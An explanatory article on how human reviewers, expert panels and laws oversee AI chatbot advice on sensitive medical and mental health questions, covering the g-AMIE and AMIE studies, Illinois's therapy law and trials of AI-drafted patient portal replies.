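# Human Reviewers and Groups in AI Advice on Sensitive Questions

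## Where people can take part in an AI's answer

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer typed questions in ordinary language on almost any subject. People ask them about matters that they might otherwise take to a doctor, a lawyer or nobody at all. In most cases the chatbot writes its answer without human help, and no other person sees the exchange. Some services involve people, either to catch mistakes or to decide what a good answer looks like. Researchers and regulators usually discuss these arrangements as human oversight.

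The arrangements for involving people matter most for *sensitive questions*, where a bad answer can seriously harm the asker or others, or where the asker reveals something they would not want widely known. For example, a man on a blood thinner asks whether he can take ibuprofen for his back. A student writes that she has been thinking about suicide and asks whether the thoughts ever stop. A tenant with an eviction notice asks how many days he has to respond. A couple whose fetus has a serious genetic condition ask whether it would be wrong to end the pregnancy. Some sensitive questions have answers that a lawyer or other expert could look up, like the tenant's, but people would disagree about any answer to the couple's.

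Survey researchers encountered the privacy concerns around sensitive questions long before chatbots existed. *Predicting the Effect of Adding a Citizenship Question to the 2020 Census* summarises the view of the methodologists Tourangeau and Yan that a question can be sensitive because it is intrusive, because people fear that others will learn their answer, or because an honest answer would make them look bad.

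The two parts of the definition conflict, because possible harm is a reason to let a second person look and the wish for secrecy is a reason not to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), allowed for both in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He argued that talks with an AI deserve the same protection as talks with doctors and lawyers, but said that the gravest risks, such as threats to someone's life, might still go to human review.

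### One question and four points of entry

Suppose a woman named Ana types this into a health chatbot late on a Friday: "I stopped my antidepressant five days ago because I think I'm pregnant. I'm dizzy and I can't stop crying. Should I start again?" A wrong answer could hurt her, and she has told nobody else about the pregnancy.

**Writing the rules.** Months before Ana types her message, somebody has decided how the chatbot should answer messages like it. The company's engineers may do this alone, or the company may convene a *rule-writing group* of experts or members of the public, who decide how an AI should answer a type of question without seeing individual users' questions as they arrive. Psychiatrists and obstetricians might write that the AI must ask about thoughts of self-harm, name the symptoms that need care the same day, and leave the decision about the drug to a prescriber.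 Engineers then turn these rules into instructions, training examples or tests. Baum and Laux (2026) call this kind of control anticipatory in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, their classification of the ways people take part in running AI systems. They count it as control over a working system only if people can later inspect what the system does and revise the rules. If nobody can revise them, writing the rules is part of ordinary product design.

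**Approving the draft.** The model now drafts a reply to Ana. Under *prior approval*, a person must approve the AI's advice before the asker sees it. The draft waits in a queue until a clinician reads it alongside her question and then sends, edits or discards it. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate, because nothing is sent unless the person acts. They contrast this with a switch, where the process runs by default but a person can redirect it. A small change of settings turns one into the other. If Ana's draft is sent automatically after ten minutes unless the clinician stops it, the clinician has become a switch, and on a busy night Ana may get an answer that no clinician has read.

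A gate also fails when the reviewer approves everything. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that tiredness, workload, poor training and screen layout can all contribute. They also warn of the reverse error, in which reviewers who have learned to distrust the machine reject good advice. One remedy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is to make reviewers form their own judgement before they see the machine's. However, this takes time, and a clinician who has already worked out what to tell Ana gains little from a draft.

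**Answering what the AI cannot.** In an *expert fallback*, the AI answers what it can and passes the rest to one or more human experts. The chatbot might explain withdrawal symptoms to Ana at once and send a psychiatrist the question of whether she should restart the drug. This works only if the software detects when a question is beyond its competence. If it gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the question never reaches the expert. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, considers it a common mistake to assume that a system will recognise its limits and hand over. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on if its designers gave it no explicit way to hand over.

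Before passing the question to an expert, the service can *de-identify* it by removing names and other details that could reveal who wrote it. Even without her name, Ana's message mentions a possible pregnancy, a drug and a date, so an expert who knows her might recognise her. If the software removes those details too, the expert can no longer answer.

**Reviewing the conversation afterwards.** In *flag review*, which happens after Ana has her reply, software picks out worrying conversations and a person decides what to do about them. Her line about crying might trigger a flag. A reviewer might then read the whole exchange and dismiss the flag, have the service show her a crisis line, or alert someone. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) divide the longest version of this process into conversation, detection, review,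 referral to the police and later use in court. The text may hardly change between these stages, but its readers and their purposes do, starting with a reviewer who judges danger from what Ana wrote to get advice. Cheon and colleagues recommend that companies send the police only cases of risk to others, and direct cases of self-harm to crisis support or emergency services.

Two numbers describe how well the flagging works. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real, and *recall* is the share of real cases that the software flags. If 50 of 10,000 conversations come from people in real danger, and the software flags 200 conversations, including 40 of those 50, its recall is 80 per cent and its precision is 20 per cent. Reviewers will read 160 conversations from people who were in no danger and won't see the conversations of ten people who were. Engineers can usually raise the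 software's recall by lowering its threshold for flagging, but this also produces more false alarms, so strangers read more private conversations.

The four designs burden different people:

| Design | Delay for the asker | Who reads the question | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-writing group | None | Nobody in the group as it arrives | Heavy at the start, then periodic revision; hardly grows with use |
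| Prior approval | Every asker waits for a reviewer | A reviewer, every time | Grows with every question |
| Expert fallback | Only askers with hard questions wait | Experts, for the questions they receive | Grows with the share that the AI passes on |
| Flag review | None for the answer itself | Reviewers, for real cases and false alarms | Grows with the number of flags |

In an invented example, a service receives 10,000 questions a day. If a clinician needs three minutes for each draft, prior approval takes 500 hours of work a day, or more than 60 eight-hour shifts. If the AI passes one question in twenty to an expert who needs ten minutes to write each answer, the fallback takes about 83 hours a day. Reading 200 flagged conversations at three minutes each takes ten hours.

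### One reviewer or several, before or after

Each of these jobs can go to one person or to a *panel*, meaning several people who judge the same question or answer, whether or not they talk to each other. Exchanging reasons before judging is called *deliberation*. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for independent checks by more than one person where a decision has legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, along with a written procedure for breaking ties. The EU's AI Act has a narrower rule. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before the organisation using the system acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

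A panel needs a rule of *aggregation* to turn several judgements into one. Suppose two of three clinicians think Ana's draft is fine and the third thinks it dangerous. Ana gets the draft if the majority decides, but not if a single objection is enough to block it. The stricter rule will hold back more bad answers and also more good ones, so the choice depends on whether releasing a bad answer or withholding a good one does more harm.

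*Inter-rater agreement* is how often independent raters reach the same verdict on the same item. In Cheon and colleagues' study, three of them rated 48 points about companies' published policies. All three agreed on 41, and they aggregated their ratings by majority vote for the other seven. High agreement can mislead when real cases are rare. If two reviewers each flag five of a hundred conversations, with no overlap, they still agree on the other ninety. Researchers therefore often add a figure that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, which is about zero in this example.

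A second independent reviewer doubles the labour and means that one more person reads Ana's message. The extra wait is small if both reviewers work at once, since the service only waits for the slower one. Deliberation takes more time, because the members need to find a time to talk or at least exchange several rounds of messages.

Review can also be live or delayed. Baum and Laux count it as live if a person can still step in before the answer takes effect, however long the review takes. If a clinician reviews Friday's drafts in one batch on Saturday morning, and no answer goes out before then, the review is live even though Ana has waited all night. The service would have to pay for a night shift to shorten her wait.

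With delayed review, Ana gets her answer without waiting for a reviewer. Staff can work office hours and read only a sample of the conversations; the EDPS checklist gives the example of auditing a tenth of the logs. Sampling reduces the work and means that strangers read fewer private messages, although the service must keep the conversations until somebody has reviewed them. By then Ana has read her answer and may have acted on it. A reviewer who finds it wrong can change what the chatbot tells the next person, but can help Ana only if the service has some way to reach her.

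### Why add people, and the case against it

The plainest reason to involve people is that the AI's draft may contain errors. A clinician may notice that the draft doesn't account for Ana's pregnancy, or may have information about local care that the model lacks. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, add that people can show empathy and attend to circumstances that a fixed standard leaves out.

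Accountability is a separate reason to involve a person, and it would still apply if the machine made fewer mistakes than the clinician, because software cannot pay damages or lose a licence. Corrêa and colleagues argue that a named overseer can be held legally answerable, and Cheon and colleagues require human review before any report to the police partly because it makes a person responsible for the decision. An organisation could abuse this argument by hiring a reviewer mainly to take the blame, and the EDPS cautions against using a human in the process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

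Another consideration is legitimacy, which the legal scholar Gilad Abiri defines in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) as a widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. People may reject an accurate system if they do not know who wrote its rules, cannot follow the reasons for its answers or have no way to get them reviewed. This matters most for questions like the couple's, where no expert can certify the right answer but somebody must still decide how the AI will respond. *The Right to AI* (2025) concludes that people affected by such systems should have a say in them. Abiri is more cautious about what companies can achieve by themselves, because fair procedures inside a firm do not settle why the firm should hold the power at all.

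One objection to human review is that it can be slow, intrusive or a mere formality, and may keep people from asking. Delay can itself cause harm, since Ana may restart the drug, or decide not to, before anyone approves her answer. Whether the wait is worth it depends on how good the AI is without help, and specialists disagree about that. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman holds that a human must always be in the loop, while the law professor Hank Greely would drop the requirement for any use where solid evidence shows that the AI does at least as well alone. Greely's test seems better for dealing with error, but it does not settle who should be responsible for the advice or who should write the rules.

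Nominal review is worse than it looks because everyone involved may believe that a safeguard exists. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers could overrule it. The EDPS reports that heavy workloads, too little training and, in some places, managers who discouraged overrides kept advisers from doing so in any meaningful way. Baum and Laux conclude that a reviewer with the time and preparation to intervene well in a few cases may protect people better than one who must click "approve" on every case.

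The last part of the objection is that human review may stop some people from asking at all. *Predicting the Effect of Adding a Citizenship Question to the 2020 Census* notes that survey researchers have found people report sensitive matters more readily on a form they fill in alone than to an interviewer. Using a chatbot is like filling in the form, and adding a reviewer makes it more like the interview. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for personal advice, describes users who value the chatbot because it lets them avoid human judgement, and one who doesn't mention his gender and sexuality in the chat because he fears the government might be tracking transgender people. Such fears don't deter everyone. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that many respondents had taken health, legal and money matters to ChatGPT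 despite their doubts about privacy. But a service that counts the errors its reviewers catch has no count of the people who left after reading the privacy notice, so its records will tend to make review look better than it is.

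## Doctors who approve AI advice before the patient sees it

Prior approval suits medicine because the law already lets a chatbot ask a patient about her symptoms but generally requires a licensed professional to tell her what illness she has and how to treat it. Doctors often share this work with nurse practitioners and physician assistants they supervise, who see patients themselves but have not trained as doctors. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) gave a Google chatbot a similar junior role. Their system, g-AMIE, interviews the patient and writes up the case, and a doctor later decides what to tell the patient.

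AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a diagnostic chatbot that Google had already tested on actors playing patients. The "g" in g-AMIE stands for "guardrailed" because this version must not give *individualised medical advice*. Vedadi and colleagues define this as a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation tailored to that patient's needs. The recommendation can be for a drug, a test, a referral or a change of habits.

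### From interview to signed message

The interview has three phases. In the first, g-AMIE asks about the main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses, and family and social circumstances. Before each reply, it updates a summary of the information gathered so far and uses this to decide whether to keep asking. Once it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis), it moves to the second phase and asks questions to help distinguish between them, revising the list at every turn. In the third phase, it gives the patient a summary to correct, invites final questions, and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.

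During the interview, a separate AI component called the guardrail agent screens each reply before the patient sees it. If it detects individualised advice, it rewrites the reply, with at most three attempts per turn so that the patient does not wait too long. Vedadi and colleagues added this check because they did not trust instructions alone to prevent such advice. Worried patients ask for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give one. When one actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and said that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities. Ana, who stopped her antidepressant in the earlier example, would get a careful interview on Friday night but no answer to her question until a doctor had approved one.

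After the interview, g-AMIE writes a note in a format that doctors have used for decades. The note covers what the patient reported, measurable findings such as blood pressure, the likely diagnoses with reasons, and a plan. The software writes these parts in that order so that the diagnosis builds on the facts recorded earlier. It then drafts a message to the patient with the proposed diagnosis and next steps.

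The doctor sees all of this on one screen, which Google designed with the help of ten outpatient physicians. The transcript appears beside the note so the doctor can compare them. The doctor can edit any part of the note and the draft message, then either send the message or replace it with a standard request to come for a follow-up consultation. This is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense because no diagnosis goes out by default.

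### The simulated trial

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases with known answers. Only half involved conditions that British government guidance expects physician assistants to handle independently. Actors played each case three times by text chat: once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and once with one of 20 early-career doctors. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians could not give advice and had to write a note and a draft message.

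Another 20 doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing whether a person or a machine had done the interview. Finally, independent physicians, who had the correct answers, rated both the original and the edited drafts.

| Outcome, as a share of cases | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
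| Interview contained no individualised advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Overseeing doctor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Leading diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Edits did not improve diagnostic quality | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters judged the overall result poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

The figures for withholding advice are less certain than they look, because only one rater checked each interview and it is not always clear what counts as medical advice. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. Three raters who had labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations agreed on 80 per cent of them. Raters judged none of g-AMIE's lapses to be definite medical advice, but they found definite advice in 15 per cent of the early-career doctors' interviews.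 One of these doctors told a pregnant patient on epilepsy medication that blood tests were on the way before the overseeing doctor had seen the case.

Calling the doctors careless would be unfair, because medical schools teach students to link their questions to a diagnosis, and practising doctors are used to sharing their conclusions with the patient. Vedadi and colleagues did not train the interviewers to hold back their conclusions or to consult by text. The researchers caution against treating the results as a ranking of the professions, or as evidence of how any of these clinicians would perform in an ordinary clinic.

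Reviewing AI advice may also save doctors time. Reviewing one of g-AMIE's cases took about 40 per cent less time than a full text consultation by a doctor, but the consultation times came from an earlier AMIE study, so the trial did not compare the two directly. Doctors probably also work more slowly when they type their questions than when they talk, so the saving would be smaller in a clinic. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing those of the human interviewers, probably because its notes were much longer. In interviews, the overseeing doctors described the reading and editing as hard work. A clinic planning its staffing would also have to allow for follow-up consultations in the cases the doctor did not approve.

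### Edits that did not improve the diagnosis

The overseeing doctors' edits to g-AMIE's drafts improved the quality of the diagnosis in only four of 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Their edits to human work helped in more cases, improving the diagnosis in ten of the cases from nurse practitioners and physician assistants and in twelve of those from early-career doctors.

These numbers are small, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about one time in twenty even if edits were as likely to help as to harm. But with only four improvements in 60, it is hard to argue that the doctors' review made g-AMIE much better at diagnosis.

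Part of the explanation may be that g-AMIE left less to correct. Editing can improve a poor diagnosis, but it can only preserve or worsen one that is already right. Vedadi and colleagues raise the related possibility of regression towards the mean, in which drafts that scored unusually well the first time would tend to score lower after any change, and weak ones higher.

They also suspect that the editors and the raters wanted different things from a note. Many edits shortened g-AMIE's text, for example by cutting the reasons for its list of diagnoses. A busy doctor may see this as an improvement, while a rater may want the lost detail. Some editors also had billing or the next clinician in mind. These differences could well explain why the edits didn't clearly make the notes more accurate or readable. They are a less convincing explanation for the diagnoses, which the raters could compare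 with the known answer. The simplest explanation there is that some doctors replaced a good diagnosis with a worse one of their own.

This looks more like the reverse error that Laux and Ruschemeier describe than like automation bias, although these doctors did not know which drafts came from a machine. The effect also varied with the task. For g-AMIE's treatment plans, the edits tended to worsen the choice of tests but improve the arrangements for follow-up.

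For g-AMIE's cases, the raters considered the doctors' decisions about the patient message appropriate only half the time. In 43.3 per cent of cases they thought the doctor had not edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7 per cent they found too little information to decide.

One benefit of the doctor's approval is accountability, which doesn't depend on the edits. Vedadi and colleagues told the overseeing doctors to act as if they would be responsible for what happened to the patient, and treat this responsibility as a reason in itself for the design.

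Doctors also often added an escalation to the drafts, whoever had written them. An escalation is a decision that the patient needs more urgent or more intensive care. One of g-AMIE's notes proposed further steps without mentioning that the patient might need to go into hospital. Correcting an omission like that may not improve the rating of the diagnosis, but it could matter more to the patient than several small improvements to a list of possible illnesses.

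Vedadi and colleagues report that the overseeing doctors also consistently corrected invented or misremembered details. Such errors occurred at a rate of 12.5 per cent for g-AMIE, no worse than for the human interviewers. Most were minor, but in one case g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The doctors' corrections are encouraging, but 60 cases are too few to show how often a tired doctor would sign a dangerous draft.

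The screen may have made the doctors' task harder. They could not ask the patient questions before deciding, and several said in interviews that they wanted more flexible ways to contact patients or escalate. They also had no training for the task. Vedadi and colleagues, all employees of Google's parent company Alphabet, therefore expect doctors and AI to do better together once the doctors have had practice. That may be right, but the trial had no group of trained doctors to test it.

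A clinic acting on this result could ask its reviewers to check the facts against the transcript and judge how urgent the case is, but to change the diagnosis only if they can point to something in the interview that the AI missed. This would keep the most useful parts of the review and limit the damage from second-guessing. Many doctors would expect to do more than this if their name is on the message.

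### A doctor watching every chat

In the simulated trial, the overseeing doctor began the review after the conversation had ended, which Vedadi and colleagues call asynchronous oversight. This still counts as live review under Baum and Laux's test, because the doctor acts before the patient receives any advice. The alternative is for a doctor to watch the chat as it happens, which a clinic in Boston tried with real patients.

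In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited patients who had booked an urgent appointment at a large primary care practice. Between April and November 2025, 100 of them completed a text chat with a newer version of AMIE, up to five days before seeing a clinician. At the end of the chat, this version gave the patient a list of possible diagnoses and, if the patient asked, next steps to discuss at the appointment.

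One of seven specially trained physicians watched each chat from start to finish through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The supervisor had to stop the chat if any of four things happened:

- the patient seemed at immediate risk of harming themselves or others;
- the conversation with the AI caused the patient serious emotional distress;
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm;
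- the patient asked to stop.

As soon as the chat was over, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

Under this arrangement, the doctor can stop the AI but does not approve each message before the patient sees it. A patient could therefore read a mistaken sentence before the doctor had time to react, which cannot happen with a diagnosis in g-AMIE's queue because a doctor must approve it first. But the doctor sees the patient's replies as they come in and can speak to the patient within minutes.

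The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, but they spoke up in three. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The number of stops is a poor measure of the number of errors, because these interventions didn't count as stops and the debrief at the end of every chat gave supervisors less reason to interrupt over a small mistake.

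Even taken at face value, zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with considerable danger. If each chat has the same probability *p* of needing a stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>. That chance is about 37 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent, and it falls to 5 per cent only when *p* reaches about 3 per cent. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without an event, the upper 95 per cent limit on its rate is roughly 3/*n*. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study period, and a rate of 3 per cent would mean more than 40 stops. To bring the limit down to one in a thousand, the researchers would need about 3,000 chats without a stop.

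The calculation also applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. The researchers excluded people with known pregnancies, and those whose main complaint was about mental health, because nobody had validated AMIE for psychiatric problems. Ana would have been ineligible on both counts. Brodeur and colleagues also acknowledge that patients may have behaved differently because they knew a doctor was watching. For instance, they might have been less inclined to challenge AMIE with something they had read online, and such challenges can lead a chatbot to give worse answers.

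Two people still got past the screening. During the chat, one turned out to have a concern related to pregnancy and the other a mental health concern. In both cases, the appointment record did not give the patient's real reason for the visit. The researchers removed both from the study, so they are not among the 100. People often give a milder reason for a visit than the true one, so a service that screens out sensitive questions by asking people what their problem is will miss some.

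The study is more informative about AMIE's medical ability. A review of patients' records eight weeks later found that AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, and had it at the top in 55. Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly overall as those of the clinic's own clinicians, though the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of examining the patient, and may also have read AMIE's transcript. Staff had to email them the transcript and its summary, which took time, and in 16 of the 60 surveys the clinicians returned, they reported having had no chance to look at either before the visit. A clinic therefore could not have relied on the appointment as a second safety check.

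Real-time supervision takes up a lot of doctors' time. The Boston arrangement occupied a physician for the whole of every chat, and the patient still needed an appointment afterwards. Brodeur and colleagues defend it as a gold standard for early research, while Vedadi and colleagues see the need to have a doctor available during the chat as the main obstacle to wider use. Some services have compromised by having clinicians respond within minutes. Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, assigns each conversation to a general practitioner, who must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over. Users opt in, and Alan excludes high-risk conversations. Therabot, a mental health chatbot, has combined automatic and human monitoring, with clinicians able to step in within minutes.

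If a patient might become suicidal during the chat, a doctor supervising in real time can step in immediately, which a doctor who approves the advice later can't do. For a question about a persistent rash, a doctor who reads the case that evening can do nearly everything a doctor watching the chat could, in less time.

### Where the law requires approval

Google's researchers chose to put a doctor in charge of the final message, whereas Illinois law requires professional review of AI advice in therapy and psychotherapy. The requirement comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 1 August 2025, and it took effect immediately. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) can investigate suspected violations and impose penalties of up to $10,000 for each.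 IDFPR (2025) reported that legislators had passed the act unanimously.

The Act requires prior approval. A licensed professional may not let AI produce therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans "without review and approval by the licensed professional". The Act's list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers and counsellors but expressly excludes physicians, so the rule is not aimed at the kind of doctor who reviewed g-AMIE's drafts.

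In another respect, the law is much stricter than Google's design. A therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or communicate therapeutically with clients at all. The Act's definition of therapeutic communication includes asking clients about their experiences in order to understand them and reassuring someone in distress. An interview like g-AMIE's would probably break the law if a therapist used it with a client, even if the therapist approved every word of the final plan, because the ban applies to the conversation itself.

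AI can still help with a therapist's records and appointments, as long as the therapist takes full responsibility. If the software works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive written notice of its purpose and agree to it. Accepting general terms of use does not count as agreement.

The Act does not define review, however. It sets no minimum time, requires no record of the therapist's changes and provides no test of whether the therapist read the plan. A therapist who skims a plan and clicks "approve" might satisfy the wording, though they would remain responsible for the result. In the Google trial, experienced doctors read the drafts and often edited them badly, so a legal duty to approve may not by itself produce good advice.

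The law also leaves a large gap around how most people use chatbots. It prohibits companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, but it exempts self-help materials and educational resources that do not claim to be therapy. It is unclear from the text whether this exemption covers a general-purpose chatbot that many people use for comfort.

Illinois's restrictions were still law in late 2026. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Illinois alongside Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. But "ban" covers quite different rules. According to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*, Tennessee prohibits companies from presenting AI as a therapist, while Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont require psychotherapy to come from a qualified professional.

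Colorado's law, in force since 12 August 2026, combines real-time supervision with approval before use. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI*, AI may take part in therapeutic communication only if the provider, the client and the AI interact in real time. For a treatment plan, the provider can give approval later. This division is sensible because a therapist can correct a plan before anyone follows it, but cannot take back what a client in crisis has already read.

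California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a similar bill on 30 September 2026. Opponents had complained that it would require clinicians to continually review and sign off on even routine AI activity. Newsom judged the bill too broad but invited a narrower one.

A bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026 would create an exception for research. Academic medical centres could study AI-assisted therapy if they monitored the systems in real time and had licensed professionals ready to intervene. Such studies could supply evidence on the mental health conversations that the Boston researchers left out. The House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on 27 March 2026, with no recorded vote, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5003* (2026).

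## People who edit and send AI-drafted replies

Many clinics give patients a portal, a secure website or app where they can see test results and write to their doctor. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), messages rose by 157 per cent during the COVID-19 pandemic and have stayed at that level. Doctors often answer them outside working hours. Hospitals have therefore begun to use AI to draft the replies. A clinician reads each draft, edits it and sends it under their own name. This is prior approval, as in the g-AMIE trial, but for everyday messages from real patients.

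*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a large Dutch hospital uses AI to draft replies. One AI model sorts each message into one of four categories: test results, medication, paperwork or general questions. The software combines the message with instructions for that category and details from the patient's record, such as age, allergies, current drugs and future appointments. A second model uses this material to write a draft. The clinician sees the draft next to the patient's message and can start a reply from the draft or a blank page.

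In one example from UC San Diego Health, a doctor turned a 103-word AI draft into a 59-word reply to a patient with knee and elbow pain. The draft suggested that the elbow might need an X-ray or physical therapy. The doctor kept the opening sentence, about the knee getting better, and rewrote the rest to explain that an X-ray would probably show little unless the patient had injured the elbow, so an examination should come first. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, point out that the draft gave clinical advice, which was outside its scope.

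### Four bad drafts out of eighteen

That doctor noticed the problem. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how often doctors notice such problems by asking 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-generated replies to invented patient messages. Four of the replies contained a serious error or omission. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of these on average, and at least 13 of the 20 missed each one. Only one doctor corrected all four.

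Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a drug, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general information about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with the typical signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which too little insulin causes acids to build up in the blood. Ketoacidosis often causes vomiting and stomach pain, so it can look like a stomach bug, but it can kill a child who does not get to hospital. Five of the 20 doctors caught the mistake in this draft.

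Between 35 and 45 per cent of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90 per cent said afterwards they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 per cent thought the drafts were safe to use.

The one doctor who caught all four errors may have been lucky rather than done anything differently. If every doctor had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, and the four chances were independent, a given doctor would have a 1-in-81 chance of catching all four. The chance that at least one of 20 doctors would do so is 1 − (80/81)<sup>20</sup>, or about 22 per cent.

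All 20 doctors worked with drafts, so the experiment cannot show how many would have missed the child's condition while writing their own reply. A tired doctor can mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug without seeing an AI draft. But a doctor writing without a draft must at least think of an explanation for the child's symptoms, and these doctors were given one.

### Why reviewers follow a wrong suggestion

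*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of the suggestion itself. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Next to each image, they saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

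When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group rated 20 per cent correctly, the middle group 25 per cent and the most experienced group 46 per cent.

The doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment also saw mostly good drafts, 14 out of 18. The researchers suspect that this made the doctors less attentive, since people grow more complacent as a machine becomes more reliable. If so, improving the drafts would make reviewers more likely to miss each remaining error.

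Better drafts could still make patients safer, even if doctors stopped checking them. Doctors in the experiment already missed two thirds of the errors, so missing all of them would increase the number reaching patients by only half. Removing more than a third of the errors from the drafts would more than offset that increase. However, the doctor's review would contribute less and less to the result, so a clinic would be mistaken to keep relying on it as a safeguard.

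The evidence for automation bias in medicine is weaker than these figures may suggest. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, concludes that the evidence comes from single studies or from designs with important limits, and does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. Doctors can also underuse good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74 per cent, and the model alone scored 92 per cent. A remedy that only made doctors more suspicious of AI would worsen this underuse.

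### Uptake and time in live pilots

In ordinary clinics, doctors ignore most drafts, which suggests that they don't trust them blindly. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that clinicians in a Stanford pilot used 20 per cent of the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) found a rate of 19.4 per cent among 75 health workers in New York over ten months. The Dutch clinicians started from the draft in 58 per cent of their replies, but in more than half of those cases they discarded nearly all of it. Only about a quarter of the replies they sent kept a substantial part of the AI's text.

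Clinicians seem to choose drafts with fewer errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic checker to count errors in drafts at Stanford. The drafts that clinicians used had 0.27 errors on average, against 0.69 for those they didn't use. But the used drafts were slightly more likely to miss a patient's need for urgent care. Clinicians may have been better at noticing a clumsy or inaccurate sentence than a missing warning. A missing warning also went unnoticed in the case of the child with ketoacidosis.

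Hospitals introduced the drafts largely to save time, but the savings have been small or absent. Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer doctors at UC San Diego to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who never got the drafts. Across 10,679 replies, the drafts increased reading time by about 22 per cent, because doctors had two texts to read. Writing time fell by about 6 per cent, a change that could be due to chance, and the replies became 18 per cent longer.

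The Dutch results follow the same pattern. Clinicians who used a good part of the draft spent a median of 53 seconds reading before they began to reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who started from a blank page. They then spent less time writing, so the total times were almost equal, at 153 and 157 seconds.

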